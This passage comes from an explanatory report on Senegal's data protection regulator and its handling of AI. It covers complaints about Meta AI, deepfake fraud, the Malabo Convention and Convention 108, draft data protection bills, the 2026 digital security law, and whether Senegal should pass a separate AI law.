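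Workers can also complain as a group. In early 2024, drivers at two haulage companies petitioned the CDP against fatigue-detecting cameras in their cabs. The petition was still open when the CDP published its notice for that quarter. The notice also lists a receipt for a mining company's fatigue detectors, so the CDP does not object to the technology in every case.

Getting public bodies to comply can be harder. One man asked the housing ministry to delete his data from a platform for a public housing programme, and the ministry confirmed in August 2020 that it had done so. A year later he received a text message asking him to enter his login details. The only action the CDP reported was asking the ministry to delete the data again.

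In the complaint most directly about AI, a WhatsApp user said in spring 2025 that he had not agreed to let Meta AI, the assistant built into the app, use his messages, images and searches, and that the settings gave him no clear way to refuse. Others sent similar reports. The CDP asked Meta for an explanation, citing the law's rules on consent, purpose, information and individual rights. It seems to have assumed that the law applies to Meta, although it is unsettled whether a user's phone counts as a "means of processing" in Senegal. The CDP did not report an outcome in its next notice.

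Meta is an awkward company for the CDP to investigate because the CDP depends on it to remove harmful posts and recover hacked accounts, and the two have run a digital education programme for teenagers together. These ties do not prove that the CDP would be lenient with Meta, but publishing the result of the Meta AI complaint would help to dispel that suspicion.

### Deepfakes and cloned voices

The CDP has publicly warned about AI fakes at least twice. According to Laïka-Ba in *Misuse of AI*, the earlier warning concerned AI-generated videos and images of public figures, religious leaders and ordinary citizens, many of whom had not consented. The CDP worried that people would use them to spread false information or damage reputations.

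The commission's alert of November 2026 was about fraud in which criminals imitate a person's voice or face to get money or confidential data from relatives, colleagues or business partners. People had recently reported such scams in Senegal and the surrounding region, according to Bassene (2026), in *Protection des données*. Xalima reported that companies and public bodies were at risk as well as individuals.

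In the alert, the CDP pointed out that a person's voice and image are personal data under the 2008 law. Using AI to record, copy or exploit them without a legal basis and without the person's knowledge is therefore unlawful. The CDP does not need a deepfake statute to treat a cloned voice as a breach, but finding whoever made it is harder.

The CDP received a complaint in early 2025 after a doctor in a senior public health post discovered a deepfake in which the doctor appeared to praise an unfamiliar medicine. The CDP sent the complaint to the Division Spéciale de Cybersécurité, the police cybersecurity unit, and asked its contact at Meta to deal with the video. It closed the file once the video had disappeared.

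The CDP did not report whether the police found the maker or how long the video stayed online. It also carelessly left the doctor identifiable, because it shortened the name to an initial but quoted the exact job title.

If a victim knows who published a fake, the CDP can do more itself. In 2019 it asked several news sites to delete a television presenter's photograph and the defamatory claims they had repeated, and the sites removed both. It could make the same request of a site that hosts a deepfake. The CDP cannot search a suspect's home or prosecute anyone, and Articles 29 to 31 do not provide compensation for victims.

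Most complaints now seem to be against people the CDP cannot easily reach. In the third quarter of 2025, it passed six of its seven complaints to the police, the prosecutor or both, and five of those six were against unknown people. A year later, it closed eight of 13 complaints and sent one to the prosecutor. The CDP has often marked cases as closed after handing them to the police, so some of the eight complainants may not have got what they wanted.

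Victims should therefore contact the police and the CDP at the same time. In 2024 the CDP told people to take urgent cases straight to the police, the gendarmerie or the cybersecurity unit. In 2021 it advised people facing blackmail over intimate images to break off contact, refuse to pay and keep screenshots as evidence, and this advice also suits deepfake victims. The CDP's contact at Meta is useful when the fake is on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

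Voice cloning over the phone is harder to address because there is no post to remove. It also usually has two victims. The person whose voice the fraudster copied has grounds for a data protection complaint, while the relative who sent the money is mainly a victim of fraud and needs to go to the police.

### Staff, money and public awareness

Critics say the CDP lacks the resources to apply the law fully, and its workload in 2026 supports this criticism. The commissioners dealt with 214 files in three plenary sessions and approved 210 of them. They handled about 71 files per session, compared with 45 a year earlier. Many files were routine, but facial recognition and cross-border credit systems need more time to review than a shop's cameras.

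The CDP's notice for the third quarter of 2025 gives no staff numbers or budget, so it is unclear whether a shortage of staff caused the drop in inspections. The CDP may lack inspectors, or it may have assigned them to the extra applications instead. It could settle the question by publishing how many inspectors it has and how many visits it planned.

Public awareness also looks weak. SenePlus reported 43 complaints for 2014, but the commission received only 18 in the first nine months of 2025. Senegalese companies hold far more personal data than they did in 2014, so one would expect complaints to rise. Some victims probably go straight to the police, as the commission advises, but others may not know that it exists.

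The CDP has put considerable effort into training and publicity. In the third quarter of 2026 it trained staff from a transport fund and a financial services watchdog, as well as armed forces inspectors, according to allAfrica's *La CDP mise sur la formation et la sensibilisation* (2026). The military course covered using AI in planning, strategy and operations. In August the CDP also spoke to young people at two Dakar beaches about social media, apps and sharing personal information online.

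The beach visits are a sensible way to reach young people, since many complaints involve threats to publish intimate videos. Training is less likely to change companies that already know the rules and find it cheaper to ignore them. The CDP probably needs to inspect those companies more often and, when one ignores a formal notice, fine it and publish the fine.

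## The Malabo Convention and the revision of the 2008 law

In 2019 the CDP began work on a replacement for Law 2008-12, which is still in force. Two international treaties on personal data also bind Senegal, and in August 2026 the National Assembly passed a digital security law that affects where AI systems may run.

### The Malabo Convention

The Malabo Convention is the African Union's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection. According to Robertson (2020), writing for the digital rights organisation CIPESA, Senegal ratified it in 2016 and was the first African country to do so. The convention needed fifteen ratifications, so it did not take effect until 8 June 2023. In September 2026, Christelle Onana of NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, described it as a framework still under construction, allAfrica reported.

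Ratification changed little for most Senegalese companies, because the convention's data chapter closely resembles the 2008 law:

| Subject | Law 2008-12 | Malabo Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Declaration, authorisation, or regulation after the CDP's opinion | The same three routes |
| Biometric data | Requires authorisation but does not define the term | The same |
| Automated decisions | Bans some decisions with legal effects, with exceptions for contracts and granted requests | Also covers decisions that significantly affect a person, without those exceptions |
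| Regulator | Independent and free from instructions | The same, and the State must give it adequate resources |
| Transfers abroad | Restricts transfers to any foreign country | Restricts transfers to countries outside the African Union |

The difference on automated decisions could matter in court. If a model rejects a bank customer's loan application, the customer may struggle to show a "legal effect" under Article 48 of the 2008 law, but could easily show a significant effect. Senegal's constitution ranks ratified and published treaties above ordinary laws, so the customer could rely on the convention. The bank would probably reply that the convention's data chapter requires governments to pass laws and gives individuals no rights of their own. The customer could reasonably answer that the rule on automated decisions is worded as a protection for individuals.

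The duty to fund the regulator is harder to use. The CDP can cite this duty when it asks for more staff, but the convention gives it no way to make the government pay.

The convention's rule on transfers does not help companies much either, because it does not appear to require Senegal to lift its own restrictions on transfers within Africa. A Dakar firm that sends customer data to a server in Abidjan must still meet the 2008 law's conditions.

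### Convention 108

Senegal also joined Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, in 2016. The European Union counts membership in a country's favour when it assesses whether that country's data protection is adequate, so joining the treaty fits the commercial aim behind the 2008 law.

The original treaty dates from 1981 and adds little on AI. A modernised version, Convention 108+, would be much more useful, but a Council of Europe committee was still discussing hopes for its early entry into force in 2026. Once in force, it will bind only the countries that ratify it.

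### What the 2008 law lacks for AI

Law 2008-12 has four gaps that matter for AI, and Convention 108+ has provisions on all of them.

**A definition of biometric data.** A fingerprint reader clearly uses biometric data, but other systems are harder to classify. A camera might estimate shoppers' ages or moods from their faces without identifying anyone, and software might recognise a customer from their typing rhythm. The supplier of either system could argue that it does not need the CDP's authorisation. Convention 108+ treats biometric data as sensitive if they uniquely identify a person, which would cover the typing software but probably not the camera.

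In an impact assessment, a controller studies how a system could harm people, and how to reduce that harm, before using the system. Applicants to the CDP do not have to describe the likely harm. If an assessment were required, a supermarket that wanted face recognition would have to consider how many innocent shoppers the system might flag as thieves.

A controller that has a personal data breach does not have to notify the CDP or the people concerned. This is especially serious for biometric data, because people cannot change their face as they would a stolen password. During the August 2026 debate on digital security, the MP Fama Ba pointed to recent cyberattacks on the Senegalese authorities responsible for civil records, taxes and public accounts, according to allAfrica's *L'hébergement des données personnelles au coeur de la plénière* (2026).

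The 2008 law's right of access does not expressly entitle people to the reasons for an automated decision. A lender could hand over an applicant's score and the data behind it, then refuse to say which data lowered the score. Under Convention 108+, the applicant would have the right to ask for the reasoning.

The Malabo Convention fills none of these gaps, so Senegal needs a new law to close them unless it ratifies Convention 108+ and that treaty takes effect.

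### The 2019 draft

The 2019 bill had at least 129 articles, compared with 78 in the existing law. Robertson listed AI, biometrics, big data, geolocation and cloud computing among its subjects.

The draft law's most important change for AI companies would have been to cover foreign services. According to Ossovi's *Commentaire sur l'avant-projet de loi portant protection des données à caractère personnel*, Article 3 would have applied to controllers abroad that offer goods or services to people in Senegal or monitor their behaviour. This would have settled whether Senegalese law applies to a chatbot that runs entirely on foreign servers, and given the CDP a firmer basis for questioning Meta about its AI assistant.

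Several other articles would have affected AI systems:

- Article 41 dealt with automated decisions about individuals.
- Article 43 required data protection by default.
- Article 57 let the regulator take up a case without a complaint.
- Article 114 required an evaluation of the risks of collecting and processing big data.
- Article 120 banned permanent video monitoring of workers, except to protect people and property.
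- Article 121 required a visible notice at any site with video surveillance.

Article 114 came closest to requiring an impact assessment, but it applied only to big data, so it might not have covered a face recognition system in a single shop. The camera rules would mostly have written the CDP's existing practice into law, since the commission already refuses cameras that film employees at their workstations.

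Robertson also welcomed a wider definition of sensitive data that included genetic data and family descent. It would have changed little in practice, because Article 40 of the 2008 law already restricts processing that reveals either.

The bill would have replaced the CDP with a new authority, the APDP, which would have had twelve members:

| Who holds the seats | CDP | Proposed APDP |
|---|---|---|
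| President's representatives | 3 | 2 |
| Ministries and the State's IT agency | 1 | 3 |
| Parliament | 2 | 1 |
| Judges | 2 | 0 |
| Lawyers, business, human rights and other outside groups | 3 | 6 |

Robertson saw the extra seats for outside groups as good for civil society. He counted four extra seats, but the seats he listed amount to an increase of three. He also noted that the president would appoint these members by decree. Ossovi was more critical and called civil society's presence "abstract" because of the bill's method for choosing its representative.

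The bill would have removed both judges from the commission, a change that deserved more attention. Judges have secure careers outside the commission and experience of ruling against the State. In their place, the bill would have given outside groups more seats, but it would also have given seats to the finance, justice and telecommunications ministries, which all handle large amounts of personal data themselves. These changes might have made the commission more representative but no more independent.

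Ossovi wrote the commentary for an initiative by CIPESA and Jonction, a Senegalese digital rights group. Ossovi's strongest criticism was of State access to data, arguing that Articles 2, 112 and 129 threatened civil liberties because they gave the authorities too much discretion. Robertson read Article 129 more favourably, as allowing genetic data to be processed only to check genetic links in court cases or criminal investigations. Both readings are plausible, since a rule can limit the purpose of a DNA search and still let the police decide whom to search. Robertson had a similar concern about the bill's policing section, which required data collection to follow a "legitimate goal" without defining one.

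The commentary also criticised the bill's rule on children under 13, which would have required controllers to take "reasonable measures" to check that an authorised adult had given consent. Ossovi wanted the bill to define these measures. Without a definition, a chatbot company could not tell whether asking for a date of birth was enough.

### The 2026 draft and the delay

The 2019 bill did not become law. After Ousmane Thiongane took over the CDP in 2024, the commission held a workshop in Saly to update the bill and its implementing decree. Thiongane wanted the new texts to address threats from AI, robotics and big data, and to fit the national strategies on AI and data, according to SenePlus' *La CDP veut renforcer la protection des données des citoyens*.

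The digital ministry put more emphasis on innovation. Aissatou Jeanne Sy, its director of information technology, suggested separating sensitive personal data from data that entrepreneurs could use, to encourage innovation and create jobs for young people. Data protection and innovation are compatible, but the distinction is risky if it means weaker protection for everything outside the sensitive category. Phone records and purchase histories can reveal a lot about someone even though neither is sensitive data by definition.

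Cherry's *Legal updates surrounding Senegal's New Deal Technologique (NDT) Horizon 2034* reports that the government unveiled a new draft in January 2026. The reform would strengthen protection against identity theft and some kinds of sensitive data processing, and bring Senegal closer to international standards. Cherry's summary does not include any of the draft's articles on AI, biometrics, sanctions or the CDP. The 2019 bill is therefore the more detailed guide to what a new law might contain, but the government may not have kept its provisions.

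In June 2026 the Council of Ministers repeated that better data protection was urgent and announced a companion bill on digital security. It did neither at its 5 June meeting, just after the president had appointed a new government. Gouvernement du Sénégal's *Conseil des ministres* (2026), on that meeting, covers the government's priorities, the budget and the football World Cup, but not data protection.

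A joint parliamentary committee examined the digital security bill on 13 August, and the full Assembly passed it a week later. The data protection bill appears not to have reached a vote by early December 2026. Cherry described it as still under development, and allAfrica reported that the CDP was still handling declarations and authorisation requests under the 2008 law in the third quarter.

Political change probably explains part of the delay. Senegal got a new president in 2024 and a new prime minister in 2026. The ministry that took part in the Saly workshop covered communication, telecommunications and digital affairs, but by August 2026 two ministers shared these subjects. Each new team had to decide whether it wanted its predecessors' bill. The 2019 text also predates the spread of chatbots, so the CDP had good reason to revise it.

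But the quick vote in August suggests that parliamentary time was not the main obstacle. Recent cyberattacks had made digital security urgent, and nobody voted against the bill. A data protection law is more awkward for ministers because it restricts their own departments and determines how much control the executive has over the regulator.

### The 2026 digital security law

The law passed as bill 25/2026 concerns critical information infrastructure, meaning computer systems whose failure would threaten the State or essential services such as health, water and electricity. All 127 MPs who voted on 20 August 2026 supported it, according to *Le parlement adopte à l'unanimité la nouvelle loi sur la sécurité numérique* (Kossonou, 2026).

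The telecommunications minister, Samba Diouf, told the joint committee that State data must stay in Senegal, but that the government may make exceptions for hosting or processing abroad because the country depends on foreign technology. He said a decree will set the rules for all other data. The MP Ousmane Diop recorded these answers in *Rapport fait au nom de l'intercommission* (2026). allAfrica's *Sécurité numérique* (2026) also reported that data must be stored in Senegal, but did not limit the requirement to State data. The committee report is the better guide because it includes the minister's distinction between State data and other data.

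These rules affect government use of AI more than private use, at least for now. Suppose a ministry wants to summarise citizens' letters with a model that runs in the United States. Each letter would leave Senegal for processing, even if the provider deleted it seconds later. The ministry would need an exception under the new law and would still have to comply with the 2008 law's rules on transfers. It could avoid both requirements by running a model in the State's own data centre or with an approved private cloud provider in Senegal. The National Cybersecurity Authority will set the standards for approving those providers.

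A private bank that uses the same model has no new hosting duty until the government issues the decree, though it will probably still need the CDP's authorisation to send customer data abroad. If the decree required banks to keep customer data in Senegal, they would find most foreign AI services much harder to use. Some MPs would welcome such a rule. In the plenary debate, Alioune Bèye objected to foreign companies holding data as sensitive as blood groups and wanted Senegalese firms to manage personal data within the country.

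Keeping data in Senegal helps protect it from foreign control and access by foreign courts. It does little to stop misuse by a Senegalese company or ministry, and it does not make a badly secured server safer. Strict hosting rules could also leave Senegalese users with weaker AI models, because many of the best ones are available only through their developers' servers.

ITWeb Africa's *Senegal adopts critical infrastructure law* reports that the National Assembly said the law could also extend to some digital services that companies provide in Senegal from equipment abroad. Regulations or international agreements would set the details. Until they exist, a foreign AI provider can't know whether the law applies to it.

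Organisations that run critical infrastructure have more immediate duties. *Sécurité numérique* (Bassene) reports that Colonel Aly Mime, head of the State's information security directorate, listed them in a television interview in September. The organisations must appoint a security officer, prepare a continuity plan, monitor their networks constantly and report significant cyberattacks within 24 hours. The cybersecurity authority may inspect them without warning, and private companies that work on their systems need accreditation.

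An AI supplier may have trouble finding out which customers these duties cover. Diouf told the committee that the list of critical infrastructure would be a defence secret, so the supplier would have to rely on what its customer was allowed to disclose. There was also confusion about telecom operators, which hold personal data on most of the population. MPs understood the bill to exclude public communications networks, but Diouf replied that it did not.

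The 24-hour rule only partly makes up for the lack of breach notification in the 2008 law. It applies to attacks on critical systems, so it would not cover a shop that accidentally published its customers' face templates. Bassene also describes no requirement for an organisation to warn people when an attacker steals their data.

After the vote, the president must promulgate the law before it enters into force. Mime spoke of the law as settled in September, but Bassene's report gives no promulgation date. Before relying on the law, a company should find the promulgated text in the official gazette, where it may have a different number. The hosting decree and the technical standards are separate steps.

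Coordination between regulators also needs work. MPs asked how the cybersecurity authority would work with the telecoms regulator, ARTP, and other sector regulators. Diouf pointed to a planned framework for ARTP and the CDP to regulate jointly. The plan is sensible, but as he described it, it leaves out the cybersecurity authority, which the MPs had asked about. A ministry that wants to use a foreign AI service could need approval under both the security law and the data law, and it should not have to work out for itself which comes first.

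### AI rules in the data law or a separate AI law

The CDP favours regulating AI through the new data protection law. Other officials agree that the rules need to change, but most have not said whether Senegal should pass a separate AI law.

Senegal's national data strategy for 2023–2028 lists AI among the subjects the country has not regulated, and lists separately the existing rules that need updating, according to Vie-publique.sn's *Stratégie nationale des données*. This suggests that AI rules would come in a separate text rather than in the revised data protection law. In September 2025 Amsatou Sow Sidibé, president of the national human rights commission, called for a legal framework with independent oversight and suggested drawing on the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to Seydi's *Artificial Intelligence*. Her proposal also points towards a separate text, because the convention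 covers democracy and the rule of law as well as privacy, and a data protection law could not easily contain all of that.

Diouf, by contrast, told MPs who asked about AI in the digital security bill that the bill covered it along with other emerging technologies, but that AI changes too quickly to name in a statute. He preferred a general duty of cybersecurity, with technical standards for AI set under it. Standards are easier to update than laws, which helps with questions such as how to secure a model against theft. They are less suited to protecting people's rights, such as a right to an explanation, because officials could weaken a standard without a vote in parliament.

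In September 2026, MPs from Senegal, Benin, Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire met in Dakar to discuss regulating AI. Aliou Sène, who chairs the Senegalese Assembly's communication and digital committee, argued for an African approach based on regional cooperation, according to Koussa's *Atelier régional sur l'IA* (2026). In October, the justice minister, Moussa Sarr, called for discussion of how to adapt regulation and human rights protection to AI and social media, as reported in allAfrica's *Le pays appelle à une réflexion sur l'adaptation du système* (2026).

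Three days later Abdoulaye Tine, the presidency's spokesman, suggested a cross-disciplinary commission on AI to deal with security threats, cyberattacks, personal data and ethics, according to allAfrica's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The CDP already handles personal data and the cybersecurity authority handles attacks, so a new commission with its own powers would add to the overlap that worried MPs in August. An advisory body would still usefully bring experts together while avoiding most of that overlap.

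The best argument for using the data law to regulate AI is that Senegal already has a regulator and a draft. Parliament could also close the four gaps without the difficult task of defining AI. In *Diagnostic du cadre politique, juridique et éthique relatif à l'intelligence artificielle*, Fofana, Niang and colleagues (2024) found no universal definition of AI and preferred the term "algorithmic decision-support systems". They judged the existing law weak on AI and recommended strengthening it.

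One of their examples also shows why a data law would not be enough. XAIL, a Senegalese start-up, has built a system to detect brain cancer early from medical images. Data protection law can control how the company obtains patients' scans and who sees them. But patients also need to know how many tumours the system misses and who is responsible if a doctor relies on a wrong result. Rules on both belong in a separate AI law or in medical regulation.

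Senegal should probably revise the data law first, because breach notification and impact assessments are useful whatever it later decides about AI. Waiting for a complete AI law would leave people without these protections for longer, and the data protection bill has already taken seven years.
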